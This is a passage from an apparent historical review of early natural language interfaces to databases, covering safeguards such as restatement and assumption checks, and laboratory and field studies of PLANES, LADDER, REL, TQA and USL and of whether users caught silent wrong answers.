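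Edgar Codd of IBM, who had devised the relational model of databases, made restatement a central part of RENDEZVOUS. The system asked the user about anything unclear in a request, and could switch to a menu when free typing left too much doubt. It then restated the whole query. In one of Codd's examples, a user wants the part numbers, quantities and suppliers of "Houston parts". The phrase could mean parts made in Houston, stored there or sent there. The system restates it as "the supplier supplied the part to a project located in Houston", and tells the user that it will list combinations of part, quantity and supplier, not three separate lists.

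RENDEZVOUS was stricter than PLANES about what it would accept. Tennant thought this made the system less likely to misinterpret a question but more likely to fail to interpret a perfectly good one.

Even a clear restatement cannot expose every error. TQA translated "gas station" into land use code 553. If its builders had listed the wrong code, and the program had used the same list to turn the code back into words, the user would have read "gas station" and approved a search for something else. Mays thought that users often could not detect errors in what builders had told a system about its subject, and considered these errors more serious than misread ambiguities.

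### Checking the user's assumptions

A restatement is also little help to the tutor who asks about Logic, because the program has interpreted the question correctly. CO-OP addressed this problem with a method developed by S. J. Kaplan. When a search came back empty or the answer was "no", the system checked which parts of the question matched anything in the database. Finin and colleagues give the example of a question about which French majors failed a course. If the database contains no French majors, the system replies "I do not know of any French majors" instead of "None".

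Applied to the invented table of results, the method would count as follows:

| Question | Students with that major | Students who took the course | Students with that major who took the course | Of those, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which French majors failed Logic? | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Which French majors failed Algebra? | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Which History majors failed Statistics? | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

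A program without such a check answers "None" to all three questions. Algebra is the only case where this means that someone took the course and passed. For Logic, the program should reply that it has no record of anyone taking the course. The Statistics question shows why the program has to check combinations as well as single items. There is a History major, and someone took Statistics, but they are different people.

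The method starts only when the answer is empty or negative, so it would not have flagged the 27 flight hours or the long list of malfunction codes. It also treats the database as complete. If a clerk had not yet entered the Logic results, the program would still report finding nobody who took the course, and the tutor might wrongly conclude that nobody had. Sparck Jones (1988), in *Robust, cooperative and transportable natural language front ends to databases*, added that users may have to wait and pay for a large search before they learn that something was wrong with the question.

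Copestake and Sparck Jones also noted that Kaplan's check does not distinguish a set that happens to be empty from one that can never have members. A search for lecturers who earn more than £20,000 may find none because nobody earns that much this year or because the salary scale stops below that figure. Mays had worked on this distinction by giving the system a description of what the database could contain, including which categories excluded each other and which relationships could hold between them. The system could then detect some mistaken questions without searching the data. It would answer "Which faculty take courses?" with "I don't believe that faculty can take courses", and add that faculty teach courses and students take them.

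Mays had implemented the method for relationships and attributes that did not exist, and outlined other uses for it. For example, a user who asks a naval database for a ship's position assumes that the position is current. This might be true of friendly ships, but the positions of enemy ships could be long out of date. Mays wanted the system to warn the user if current data had never been available.

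These corrections are only as good as the description the builders write. If they wrongly record that only faculty can teach graduate courses, the system will correct users who are right. A helpful reply may also need facts from outside the database. Sparck Jones imagined a user asking about bronze screws when the database held the colours and weights of parts but not their materials. To explain the problem, the system would have to know that bronze is a material.

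### Building questions from menus

Another safeguard was to replace free typing with menus of phrases, as Tennant and colleagues did in a system they described in 1983. Copestake and Sparck Jones thought its advantage was that it made the restrictions on queries explicit.

The menus should also prevent some wrong answers. Users cannot add a word that the program will ignore, and the builders can offer a separate phrase for each meaning of "hours". But the menus would not correct a false assumption. If they offer "French majors", "failed" and "Logic", the tutor can build the same question as before and get the same true but misleading answer. Users also can no longer phrase questions in their own words, which was much of the reason for using ordinary language.

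### Friendly language and mistaken plans

Finin and colleagues thought misunderstandings would do more harm in expert systems, programs that give advice or diagnoses, than in databases. Someone who asks a database for a fact may be able to tell that the answer is strange, but people who ask for advice usually know less about the subject and may not have worked out exactly what their problem is.

Finin and colleagues argued that such a system has to define its terms, restate questions and correct misconceptions, which the interface cannot do without support from the underlying reasoning and stored knowledge. Programmers call a pleasant notation that adds no new abilities "syntactic sugar". Finin and colleagues warned that fluent English without this support would be "syntactic arsenic". They drew on conversations between human experts and the people they advised, but did not test whether friendlier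 language made users of a program more credulous.

Sparck Jones drew a related distinction between friendly and cooperative behaviour. A program that quietly changes "Jons" to "Jones" spares the user a tedious exchange about a typing error. But a user who believes there is a supplier called Jons will then mistake facts about Jones for facts about Jons. She recommended a conservative approach in which the system shows users its corrections.

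Sometimes a question is clear and makes no false assumptions about the data, but a correct answer will not help the person who asked. *Right Answers to Wrong Questions* (Kilian, 2025) summarises interviews with workers at airport information desks about such requests. In one example, a passenger asks where the tax refund station is before checking in. The passenger has to check in, then reclaim the bags for a customs inspection, and only then go for the refund, so exact directions to the station would be correct but useless. Kaplan's check would not flag the question, because the station exists.

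The desk workers tried to spot these requests by looking for something that did not fit the passenger's situation, and then guided the passenger through the task. Passengers often resisted. They believed their question was fine, expected a quick answer, and became frustrated when the worker asked a question in return. Some accepted the correction only when they saw it in an official handout. These are the workers' accounts, and Kilian does not say in the summary how common the problem is. The accounts suggest that a safeguard can annoy the people it helps, who don't yet know they need it.

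### Whether users caught the errors

The designers of these safeguards mostly reasoned about what users would notice instead of testing it. Mays wrote that users would usually detect a misread ambiguity if the paraphrase differed meaningfully from their question, but he reported no test of this. A system that misread a question could still return a plausible answer, and Sparck Jones called displaying the query or a paraphrase an "adequate conventional solution" to this problem. Two years later, she and Copestake wrote that simple templates rarely produced paraphrases that were both comprehensible and unambiguous. They also found very little published work on practical testing of natural language interfaces.

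A proper test would give people questions that the program sometimes misreads, and count how many wrong restatements they reject and how many correct ones they approve. They would probably miss some of the wrong ones. The restatement of the request for Joshi's reports differs from what the user meant only by a date at the end, which is easy to overlook. And if nearly every restatement is correct, users have less and less reason to read the next one carefully.

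## Laboratory tests of early database interfaces

Tennant's test of PLANES is the best-documented early study of how people fared with a program that often misunderstood their questions. He gave participants blank tables and graphs to fill in with the program's help, then marked the results. This let him distinguish wrong answers that participants had accepted from answers they never got.

### Fourteen pilots and seven problems

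The 14 participants were students at the University of Illinois Aviation Institute, a few weeks from qualifying in aircraft maintenance. All were pilots, with an average of 218 flight hours, and they knew civilian flight and maintenance records. Tennant gave them a written description of the data, including abbreviations such as NOR, but did not tell them how the database was organised or how to phrase a question. He also switched off the program's help system.

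The students all received the same seven problems in random order. One was an empty graph for the NOR hours of plane 4 in each month of 1973. Another was a table with four blanks, for the numbers of F4 and A7 aircraft that were out of action or not fully equipped in July 1972. Tennant used graphs and tables so that the wording of the problems would have little influence on how the students worded their questions. An expert could have solved all seven with eight questions, but the students asked about 28 each, in sessions of an hour and a half to two hours.

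They typed 429 inputs in all. Tennant set aside 27 that ran into faults unrelated to language, most often a file that would not close. He classified the other 402 as follows (the counts are worked out from his percentages):

| What PLANES did | Share | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Processed the input properly | 68.4% | 275 |
| Processed it improperly | 29.1% | 117 |
| Could not interpret it | 2.5% | 10 |

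Some of the students' questions were unclear, but Tennant still counted bad responses to them against the program. He reasoned that any such program will receive unclear questions and can always reply that it doesn't understand.

PLANES gave that reply to only about 10 of the 127 inputs it failed on. Yet wrong answers in the students' tables accounted for less than 10% of the points they lost, which suggests that they did not believe whatever came back. They lost the great majority of the points because they ran out of time, or because they tried to get the data and knew they had failed.

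Each problem was worth ten points, with partial credit if some of the data were correct. The average student solved five of the seven problems, and so lost something like 20 points out of 70. On that rough estimate, wrong answers cost each student less than two points, or fewer than three whole problems among all 14 students. (Tennant's account of the scores is not entirely consistent. He writes that four students answered all seven problems, but also that nobody solved one of them. Perhaps some of the answers were incomplete.)

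### How much the result can show

The PLANES students were untrained, and the program mishandled more than a quarter of their questions, usually without reporting a problem. Yet they wrote down few wrong answers. Their main difficulty was getting the right data in the time they had. These results do not fit a simple account of early overtrust, in which untrained people mistook a program's use of English for understanding and believed what it printed.

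The list of inputs shows some students recovering from mistakes. While working on the July 1972 table, one student asked about July 1974, then about F4s in July "1917", and then about F4s in July 1972. The list doesn't include the program's replies, so it is unclear whether the student spotted the wrong years in a paraphrase, in the results or on the screen while typing.

The paraphrases probably helped students catch misreadings, because the student had to approve one before each database search. An "improperly processed" question may therefore never have led to a wrong answer on the student's screen, and a student who did see a wrong answer may not have believed it. Tennant does not report how many misreadings the students stopped by rejecting a paraphrase, or how many they noticed only from the results, so the share of the program's errors that they caught is unknown.

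The blank tables also showed students what form the answer should take, so a student who needed twelve monthly figures and got a single total could see that something was wrong. The students could also be fairly sure that the data existed, so an empty result would have looked like a failure to them, whereas a Navy officer who asked the same question out of curiosity might have taken an empty result as a fact about the plane.

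Tennant had also made the problems easy for PLANES. In preliminary trials, he had asked people who knew aviation but had never used the program to write realistic problems for others to solve. Many of these problems lay outside its conceptual coverage, and some needed data on pilots, which the database did not contain. Success rates were very low, so he wrote the problems for the main test himself and kept to the subjects that PLANES covered best. He avoided anything that might call for a list of dates, because users in the trials had spent too long trying to get around that limitation. With harder problems, students would presumably have seen more misreadings, but these might have been easier or harder to notice.

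PLANES also gave the students reasons to be careful. It mishandled almost one question in three and took an average of 68 seconds to respond. People who have just watched a program fail are likely to look closely at its next answer, so the test cannot show how the same students would have behaved with a program that was right 95% of the time.

The sample of 14 people was small, and their experiences differed widely. PLANES responded properly to 39.1% of one student's inputs and 89.4% of another's, with the other students spread fairly evenly between. Tennant also counted how many new kinds of error each successive student revealed. He hoped the number would fall quickly, but it was too erratic to show a trend.

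### The users PLANES understood best

Tennant's *What Makes Evaluation Hard?* reports that the students whose questions PLANES understood most often had less success with the problems. His thesis is more cautious, reporting that the expected correlation between having questions understood and solving problems did not appear, and that many of the best-understood students made relatively little progress.

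The graph for plane 4 shows how this could happen. One student typed "How many NOR hours did plane 4 have in Jan of 1973" and then repeated the whole question for each of the other months. PLANES handled all twelve properly. Another student got the same data with "List the NOR hours in each month of 1973 for plane 4", which counted as one success. Students who solved this problem with one or two questions had overall success rates about 20 percentage points lower than those who went month by month. But the students who asked fewer questions had more time left for the other problems, and they used some of it on questions that were difficult for PLANES.

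Some students failed several times before they found a compact wording. Repeating a simple question that had worked was safer but slower, especially since each reply took more than a minute. After the first question, students could have typed just "Feb", then "Mar", and PLANES would have filled in the rest, but none of them tried this.

Some PLANES users also avoided pronouns, conjunctions and shortened questions, even though this meant a lot of retyping. When Tennant asked why, they often said they had assumed the system could not handle them. These users at least partly underestimated how much language the program could handle, since it accepted some pronouns and many shortened questions.

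The percentage of questions a system understands is therefore a poor guide to how useful it is. The preliminary trials had shown that this percentage also depends heavily on who writes the problems. Tennant concluded that success rates meant little unless the evaluator could describe how well the problems matched the system's conceptual coverage.

### LADDER and the question of training

The PLANES students started with almost no instruction. Two years before Tennant finished his thesis, Miller, Hershman and Kelly had taken a different approach when they evaluated LADDER, the Navy interface to several databases. Tennant described their test as carefully controlled but objected to several of their choices.

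The thirteen participants all had first-hand experience of search and rescue operations. Several days before the test, they received a packet that described the test and the database's contents, files and field abbreviations. Just before the test they had 90 minutes of training, which began with a tutorial on LADDER's grammar and on editing queries. They then typed in five model queries word for word and wrote out queries for 39 requests on paper. A LADDER expert criticised each attempt and gave them five acceptable ways of making each request, or 195 model sentences in all.

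The test consisted of 15 requests for information during a simulated rescue. An expert could have met them all with 18 queries. Most called for simple retrieval, such as finding a ship's owner and nationality. The instructions were in English, and participants could have entered some almost unchanged, such as "Which of these ships has a doctor aboard?"

The evaluators lost one person's data. They also excluded two people who had great difficulty with LADDER and made little or no headway, which left ten in the analysis. Tennant thought that difficulty was not a good enough reason to discard them. Their exclusion matters in a study of how well people can use a system, because they were a sixth of the participants whose data survived. Without them, the results describe only people who could make some progress.

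He objected mainly to the training. People already know English, he argued, so the test should have measured how well LADDER handled their English instead of how well they could learn LADDER's. The evaluators had considered this, but wrote that without any training LADDER would certainly have proved severely limited, because it was so restrictive about grammar and vocabulary. They expected more training to raise the rate of acceptable queries, and chose a moderate amount as a fair test of the technology as it stood.

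Both positions are reasonable, but for different purposes. A navy that intends to train its staff needs to know how trained staff perform. However, testing trained staff reveals little about overtrust among newcomers, because the staff have already learned many of the system's limits in training. Tennant later suggested dividing users into five classes, from people with a passing knowledge of the subject to those familiar with the database and its software. A system might handle an expert's "What are the NORMU for AAFs in 71 by month?" well but handle the same request badly when a newcomer phrased it in everyday words.

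### Written tests in New York and Regensburg

Neither test compared the interface with anything else. Jarke, Krause and Vassiliou (1984), in *Studies in the Evaluation of a Domain-Independent Natural Language Query System*, argued that a system's performance alone is informative only if it is close to perfect or so bad that any alternative would be better. Otherwise, evaluators need to compare it with a rival such as a formal query language. The paper brings together studies of USL, IBM's interface to relational databases, in English and German. The studies involved about 100 people and more than 12,000 queries, which was most of the evidence of this kind published by then.

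Unlike PLANES, USL did not question users about unclear requests and gave them little feedback. Jarke and colleagues point out that in this respect it resembled a formal query language.

Researchers at New York University compared USL with SQL in a written test. In this kind of test, participants read a description of the data someone needs, such as the first and last names of alumni in California whose last names start with S, and write a query to obtain it. Judges then decide whether the query would have worked. The scores do not show whether participants knew when they had gone wrong. No program runs the queries, so someone who writes a question that USL would have misread never sees it rejected or a wrong answer returned, and can neither notice the error nor be misled by it.

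The University of Regensburg, which studied the German version, ran several small laboratory experiments alongside its field research, using students and a small database. Some tested how people learned a formal language. Such tests are needed because the usual case for natural language interfaces assumes that formal languages are hard to learn. If people can learn one in a few hours, a natural language interface that also requires training is much less appealing. Jarke and colleagues note that in written tests of SQL, people consistently got 55 to 70% of queries right after a few hours of instruction.

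### A person in place of the program

People adapt quickly to a program's limits, so their questions to a real system may not show what they would have liked to ask. Some researchers therefore replaced the program with a person who read the questions and typed the answers. Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study when participants believe they are using a computer.

In 1975, Ashok Malhotra ran an experiment at MIT to find out what managers would want from an information system. Participants thought they were using a program, but an experimenter answered them, playing the part of a "perfect" system. They asked for data and also asked what the system could do ("Can you calculate percentages?" and "Do you have a forecasting model for demand?"). According to Tennant, some participants kept their requests simple even after the system had seemed to understand almost everything, because they believed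 they were talking to a computer and that its understanding must be limited.

Raymonde Guindon and colleagues found similar restraint in 1986 among participants who were told they were using an English interface to a statistical advice program. The participants used fewer passives, pronouns and sentence fragments than people do in informal speech. The researchers compared this simplified style to the way adults talk to small children.

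Tennant wanted to avoid that restraint. In what he called completeness testing, he told participants that a researcher would answer them through the terminal. They came from the same group of aviation students but received a single open-ended problem, which was to find out why NOR hours per plane had been 25% higher in 1971 than in the other years. Tennant took the problem from a Navy report on how the database would be used.

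They asked for much more than PLANES could have provided. Many wanted sums and averages. One asked whether parts supply had been "having an off year", and another wrote, "I don't understand these numbers." They also checked what was possible before asking for it. One person, for example, asked whether a count of the maintenance jobs on plane 34 was available. Nobody in the PLANES test had asked about the system's abilities. Tennant thought these participants were being cautious because some of their earlier requests had been impossible or would have taken too long.

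None of the participants simply told the researcher to investigate the high figures for 1971. They broke the problem down and asked for data, even though they knew they were asking a person. Because they knew this, their questions cannot show what they would have expected from a machine. Malhotra's study is better evidence of that, and it suggests that people in the 1970s expected computers to have trouble with complicated language. They were less sure what information a system would hold, so they asked about it.

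Small and Weldon used a simulated interface to compare natural language with a structured query language. Jarke and colleagues thought simulations could give useful hints about whether a natural language interface was desirable, but usually could not establish whether it was feasible. When a person answers every question, researchers can see what users might do with a very good system, which may be far beyond what programmers can build.

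### Talking to people and to REL

Bozena Thompson's *Linguistic Analysis of Natural Language Communication with Computers* compared how people communicate with a computer and with each other. In her experiments of 1979 and 1980, participants worked on a real Navy task, loading cargo onto ships. Some pairs worked face to face and others through linked terminals. Another 21 people worked alone with REL, a real system that she had helped to develop. They received a short manual, but few seemed to have studied it.

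| | Face to face | Two people at terminals | Person and REL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.8 |
| Share of words in full sentences | 68.8% | 72.8% | 89.3% |
| Words such as "okay" and "so", per message | 1.1 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

Sentences were short in all three settings, which Thompson attributed partly to the task. The people using REL wrote more formally and with less variety. Almost three quarters of their sentences were simple, such as "List the decks of the Alamo", and only 3.4% contained a pronoun. They seldom used shortened questions, although REL handled these well. Thompson suggested that this was because they were unfamiliar with the system and wrote in a more formal style. Many also repeated a form of question that had worked, much as the PLANES students did.

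Participants sent REL 1,615 messages, and it could parse 1,093, or 68%. It responded to most of the others with "Input error, please re-enter request", which did not identify the problem. Participants tended to blame their grammar. One person tried four versions of a question about the hatches on a ship, changing the grammar and switching between "hatch" and "hatches", when the problem was that "hatch" was not in REL's vocabulary. Another had seven requests rejected before "C of sandbag?" worked, and the last of the seven differed only in ending with a full stop instead of a question mark.

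Thompson counted 446 errors. Missing vocabulary caused 36% of them, and grammar only 14%. The users knew they had failed but often misjudged why, as the theory of habitability would predict.

A few participants treated the computer almost as a person, typing "thank you", "are you a computer?", "why don't you understand my question?" and "you lie". Thompson thought this might be partly because most participants were students at the California Institute of Technology. There were only 46 such remarks, and some hardly suggest excessive trust.

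Thompson's count of errors includes only messages that REL could not parse. If REL parsed a question but answered a different one, the exchange counted as a success. Her figures therefore measure visible failures well but do not measure silent errors.

### The case for simulation

In *User studies and the design of Natural Language Systems* (1989), Whittaker and Stenton of Hewlett-Packard reviewed ways of testing natural language interfaces and argued that most failed to show what people would type when they had a real task to complete. Sets of test sentences usually consisted of single, unconnected questions, and written tests also tended to ask for everything in one query. Field studies involved real work, but the systems were so fragile that people changed their language to suit them.

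Whittaker and Stenton considered Wizard of Oz studies the most promising alternative, but criticized earlier ones for describing users' language too generally. A designer who knows that people use fewer sentence fragments with a computer, for instance, still does not know which fragments a system has to handle. Whittaker and Stenton proposed collecting questions through a simulation and then running them through a real program.

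Experimenters told 12 people that they were using an English interface to a database of paintings by Van Gogh and other artists. The participants had to find sets of paintings that met several conditions, such as all coming from different cities. A person at another terminal looked up the answers in paper tables. This person answered everything except attempts to get the whole solution at once, to which they replied "Too much information to process".

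The participants typed 384 requests, which Whittaker and Stenton then entered into HPNL, a prototype built by their company. The most common problem was unknown words, with 401 instances. They linked 184 of these, or about 45%, to the fact that people were carrying out a task:

- In 102 cases, the words had to do with selecting or arranging sets of results, such as "arrange".
- In 63 cases, they referred to other parts of the conversation. One person wanted a painting whose theme was "different from those already mentioned".
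- In 19 cases, they referred to the database itself, as in "What information on each painting is there?"

Designers could easily add some of these words. Others were harder to add, because the program would have to keep a record of exactly which paintings it had listed, and "already" could refer to the last answer or to the whole session. Whittaker and Stenton argued that other methods might never have revealed these needs. They acknowledged that it was difficult to choose a typical task, and wanted more field studies to help researchers choose one.

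Simulation was a good way to find out what people wanted to ask. As these researchers used it, it was less useful for studying trust, because the person at the other terminal was trying to give correct answers. They could have tested whether users noticed errors by having that person sometimes answer a slightly different question on purpose.

### What a two-hour session leaves out

Jarke and colleagues thought laboratory experiments were best for studying how quickly people learn a language and which parts of it cause trouble, and warned against using them to judge a system's overall usefulness. It wasn't clear whether people would do better or worse at work than in the laboratory. Students may have little reason to try hard, while people with a real job to do can be more demanding and may abandon a system if they can get the answer another way. A larger database also brings longer waits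 and more complicated questions.

The PLANES students had only two hours with the system, which is a serious limitation for studying overtrust. They could not build up the confidence that comes from months of good answers, or the carelessness that might follow. They also had no easier source to consult and no decision to make. Writing a number in a table is a weak form of reliance, since a wrong number has no consequences for the writer.

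Most of the tests recorded whether a program accepted a question, whether judges approved a written query, or which words people used, not whether users believed the answers. Tennant's marked tables came closest to measuring belief, but he could mark them only because he had set the problems himself. When people bring their own questions to a database, usually nobody can mark the results for them.

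## Field studies of early database interfaces

Most researchers who studied people at work counted how many questions a program accepted, because the computer could record that. Few builders made even this count. In 1981, Sondheimer complained in *Evaluation of Natural Language Interfaces to Database Systems* that for too long the field had offered, at best, a list of typical questions that a system had processed correctly.

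### LUNAR at a conference

LUNAR succeeded on 78% of the 111 requests that geologists made at a lunar science conference. Apart from clerical errors, it failed to parse or interpret only 10% of the requests, or about 11.

The geologists spoke their questions to a typist, who took care of spelling, punctuation and abbreviations. Spelling and punctuation caused 30% of the errors in the cargo-loading experiments with REL, according to Thompson in *Evaluation of Natural Language Interfaces to Data Base Systems*. One of the geologists' recorded requests includes "K / RB RATIOS", and Tennant wondered whether the geologist had said "potassium rubidium ratios" and whether LUNAR would have accepted those words.

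Someone also screened out requests that LUNAR could not cover. Many geologists had asked their questions before anyone could tell them what the database contained, so the discarded requests would have shown what experts wrongly assumed the program could answer.

### A year in the White Plains planning department

TQA had a much longer trial. The White Plains planning department had five professional staff and a consultant, and IBM let them use the system for free. They knew their files well, often down to the numerical codes. Most of the questions came from one planner, who was the department's contact with IBM. Colleagues sometimes used his sign-on, so the log does not show who asked each question.

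Damerau counted these events in 1978:

| Event | Number | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 788 | 100% |
| Completed | 513 | 65.1% |
| Parsing failed | 147 | 18.7% |
| Unknown word | 119 | 15.1% |
| Processing broke off, usually a machine failure | 53 | 6.7% |
| Error in the TQA program | 39 | 4.9% |
| User cancelled | 21 | 2.7% |

The categories overlap because a user could correct an unknown word and still get an answer. "Completed" means TQA searched the database and responded. This category includes 61 replies of "nothing in the data base", so TQA returned some data for about 452 queries, or 57%.

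Most of the 61 replies were true, but in January a fault in the grammar produced four readings for each of two questions, and every reading led to the false answer "nothing". Most of the other false replies involved people's names, which the city's files recorded in some ways that IBM had decided were not worth handling. A planner who asked "What properties does Longo own?" could have wrongly concluded from such a reply that Longo owned none.

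Damerau published all the year's questions, with separate lists of those that failed to parse, failed for another reason or returned "nothing". He did not list questions for which TQA returned the wrong data, and his tables do not show what users did after TQA wrongly returned "nothing".

The completion rate partly reflects help from IBM. Its staff kept repairing the program during the year, and a planner who couldn't get an answer could telephone a developer and ask for a wording that worked. The May 1979 version answered a little over 60% of the failed questions satisfactorily when the team reran them.

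The regular users learned that TQA could not handle some language, such as pronouns, "each" and certain comparisons, and avoided it. They also never tried several constructions that TQA accepted. The student interns who arrived in the summer were less careful, and sometimes just played with the system. In July, unknown words came up 31 times in 87 queries, partly because some questions were about subjects outside TQA's files. The interns had misjudged the system's coverage, but they found out at once because TQA displayed the unrecognized word.

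The planners mostly wanted totals and averages, such as the number of dwelling units in a neighbourhood. They could look up a single parcel in the printed files, and sometimes did so when TQA was slow, but they could not easily check a total that way. In May and June one planner used TQA to check figures for a table in a large report, asking for the area of one type of house in one zone after another. Damerau thought such runs of questions built confidence in the system. The figures presumably came from another source, so any disagreement would have exposed an error in either the figures or TQA's answers.

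Use fell from 180 queries in March to eight in December. Damerau gives reasons for the drop other than disillusionment. Builders were working on the office, and a new director had moved the staff to administrative work and given much of the planning to outside consultants, who had no easy access to the terminal. The planners he spoke to were very positive about TQA. IBM disconnected it at the end of 1979, partly for legal reasons and partly because the team expected to learn little more there.

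### A school in Mannheim

The largest of these studies took place at the Karl-Friedrich-Gymnasium, a secondary school in Mannheim. Three teachers used the German version of USL to study their pupils' progress. They wanted to know, for instance, whether low marks in mathematics in earlier years predicted marks at graduation. The database held 41,250 grades for 430 pupils, along with their social background and any years they had repeated.

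Between August 1978 and September 1979, the teachers spent 157 hours with the system and asked 7,278 questions. The 1984 review by Jarke and colleagues gives these error rates:

| | Questions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Main user | 6,603 | 6.9% |
| Second teacher | 582 | 16.9% |
| Third teacher | 93 | 31.1% |

This was therefore mostly a study of one person. An observer sat beside the teachers and introduced himself as a researcher who knew the system only superficially, so they would not expect help. The teachers also reviewed their results at home and noted which parts of a problem they had solved.

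One teacher used USL to write a research paper on the school's grades, and the school published it in its annual report. Publishing results from a system shows much stronger reliance on it than filling in a table for an experimenter. The review treats the paper as evidence that USL had solved the teacher's problem, but mentions no independent check of the figures.

IBM then tried to adapt the successful version for one of its technical service departments, whose database recorded maintenance hours, computer systems and customers. The first user had queried this database in a formal language for five years. About 53% of his questions failed, and the team could not reduce the error rate to a level he would tolerate. The team had planned to bring in other users who knew no formal language, but the trial never reached that stage.

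### English against SQL in New York

*A Field Evaluation of Natural Language for Data Retrieval* (Jarke, Turner and colleagues, 1983) describes a New York University study that compared English with a formal query language on real requests. The study used the English version of USL and a database of the business school's graduates and their donations.

The researchers had hoped that deans and fund-raisers would use the system themselves, but these people had neither the time nor the patience. Eight paid intermediaries, aged 22 to 30 and with little computing experience, used it for them. An intermediary met the person who needed information, queried the database and reported the answer. Four began with English and four with SQL. After about six weeks, each group learned the other language and switched.

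The intermediaries received 39 requests. Most requests went to at least one person working in each language, which made 87 tasks in all, and the intermediaries typed 1,081 queries. The researchers then judged the results:

| Result of the task | English | SQL |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially correct | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| Partly solved | 34.2% | 23.3% |
| Not solved | 48.7% | 32.5% |

The same eight people had done about equally well in both languages on a written test. At work, they attempted 28 of the requests in both languages. SQL gave the better result on 17, English on five, and there was no difference on six. Among tasks that could be fully solved in the language used, the success rate was still only 23.6% for English, compared with 52.4% for SQL, so USL's lack of some functions, such as sorting, does not explain the gap.

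The English result rests on only about seven successful tasks, and one person completed more than half of them. English users solved 4.8% of their tasks in the first phase, when the program had several serious bugs, and 30% in the second. The requests were somewhat easier in the second phase, so the repairs may not explain all of the improvement. SQL users went from 39.1% to 50%.

This study also recorded how the intermediaries judged their own results. They reported at least partial success in 17.3% of English sessions and 39.1% of SQL sessions, while the researchers put the true figures at 26.6% and 45.1%. As a group, the intermediaries therefore underestimated their success, especially in English. These totals could conceal some sessions that an intermediary wrongly believed had succeeded, but in English there could have been no more than about one such session in six.

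The intermediaries also graded how well the language had suited each session's work, on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions with the same grade had similar results in both languages. For example, 50% of the English sessions and 51% of the SQL sessions graded 3 produced no solution. The intermediaries do not seem to have graded English more generously because it was familiar. However, their confidence in their plan before a session had no significant relation to whether the plan worked.

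All eight said they preferred SQL. They found it more predictable than English, where a slight rewording of a successful question could fail. But they thought complicated requests were often easier to write in English. Several weeks later, five of them returned for six more tasks each and could choose either language. They chose SQL 26 times out of 30, even though the researchers had modelled two of the tasks on requests where English had clearly done better.

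### Repairing a failed question

When an English query failed in New York, people reworded it 37% of the time and tried the same query again 11% of the time. With SQL, they reworded 20% of failed queries and retried 30%, usually with minor changes. Jarke and colleagues attributed this to poor feedback. The English system rarely showed which part of a question had caused the failure, so users had to reword the whole question. They often became so focused on finding a wording that would parse that they drifted from their original request.

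Typing errors may be a simpler explanation for part of the difference. SQL queries were about three times as long as English queries, and typing errors spoiled 31% of the SQL queries, compared with about 10% of the English ones. Users therefore had more reason to retype SQL queries.

The teachers in Mannheim had more freedom and often varied their wording even when it made no difference to the answer, unlike the many PLANES and REL users who repeated whatever had worked. They coped well when the system lacked a synonym, but word order caused serious trouble. USL accepted the German equivalent of "pupils who not promoted in class 5 are" and rejected "pupils who not promoted are in class 5". Users often found no effective way around such errors and did not learn to avoid them. This fits Watt's view that forbidden sentence structures would be a bigger obstacle than missing words.

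Thompson was more optimistic about adaptation and found that users were very good at it. They paraphrased, simplified their grammar and adopted any special device that helped with the task. In Mannheim and New York, questions did not become steadily more complex as people gained experience, though some researchers had feared they would.

Adaptation can also lead people to underestimate a system. The New York researchers observed that once users realised a feature did not work, they rarely tried it again, even after it was fixed. If IBM had changed TQA to handle "each", the White Plains planners might never have found out.

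### Why the teachers did better

The error rate for English queries in New York was 77% in the first phase and 82% in the second, compared with 6.9% for the main teacher in Mannheim. Both sites used versions of the same program. The 1984 review gives several possible reasons for the difference but no conclusion about which of them explain it.

People in New York worked at printing terminals over slow, noisy telephone lines, and the computer was so busy that they often waited more than 10 or 20 minutes for a response. After excluding queries spoiled by line noise, the review still found error rates of 69% and 75%. Line noise therefore explains only a small part of the gap, although the long waits and overloaded machine must also have contributed.

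The English version was also new, while the German one had been through several trials. But some of those trials had gone badly too. The error rate was 46% in a small test on customer planning and about 40% in another on room allocation. The service department also used the German version, and its error rate was 53% in a trial that came after the success in Mannheim.

In Mannheim, the builders adapted USL whenever a problem appeared in a session, but the New York researchers kept its vocabulary fixed so that the comparison with SQL would be fair. Gaps in the vocabulary and other design omissions caused about 18% of the failures in New York. The researchers were also across the Atlantic from the developers in Heidelberg, and may not have set up the application accurately.

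The main teacher had helped design the school's application and was pursuing his own question, while the New York intermediaries were handling other people's requests. His two colleagues used the same program and data but had error rates of 17% and 31%. Given this and the failure at the service department, the most convincing explanation is the fit between the program and one particular user. The main teacher's error rate changed little after an initial phase, so most of the fitting presumably happened early.

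The English-language study is therefore a fair test of a prototype that researchers installed and left largely unchanged. The school study better shows what the same approach could do with a committed user and the system's builders close at hand. Neither study gives a typical error rate for natural language interfaces.

### Where false beliefs would appear in the records

The main measures in these studies are not comparable, and each would treat a wrong answer that the user believed in a different way.

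| Study | Main measure | How a believed wrong answer would appear |
|---|---|---|
| LUNAR | Requests handled satisfactorily | As a failure, if the builders noticed it |
| TQA | Queries that received a response from the database | As a completed query |
| USL in Mannheim | Situations in which the dialogue failed | As an error, if the teacher or the researchers noticed it |
| USL in New York | Correctness of queries and tasks | As an incorrect result that the user reported as a success |

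Only the New York researchers recorded both whether the work was correct and what the user thought of it. But they published these as separate totals and did not report how many sessions users wrongly called successful.

Their query figures give some idea of how often silent errors could have occurred. About 15% of English queries ran to completion, but only 8% of all English queries produced output that was at least partly correct. If all of that output came from completed queries, nearly half of the completed English queries returned something empty, useless or wrong, compared with about a fifth of the completed SQL queries. Users would have recognised many of these results as useless, which may be one reason they so seldom reported success.

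As in the PLANES test, acceptance rates were a poor indicator of how many tasks users completed. Between the two phases in New York, the share of English queries that ran to completion fell from 16.6% to 13.7%, while the share of tasks with essentially correct results rose from 4.8% to 30%.

### INTELLECT in business

In 1984 the review noted that nobody had reported a formal study of the performance of INTELLECT, which it called the only commercially successful natural language interface so far. INTELLECT should have been the best source of evidence, since its users were paying customers. Larry Harris, who developed both INTELLECT and its prototype, ROBOT, had described ROBOT's use in 12 commercial applications and the kinds of sentence it handled poorly. The review puts language-related errors at about 20% in the informal studies of ROBOT and LUNAR, but adds that these studies ignored some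 other kinds of failure.

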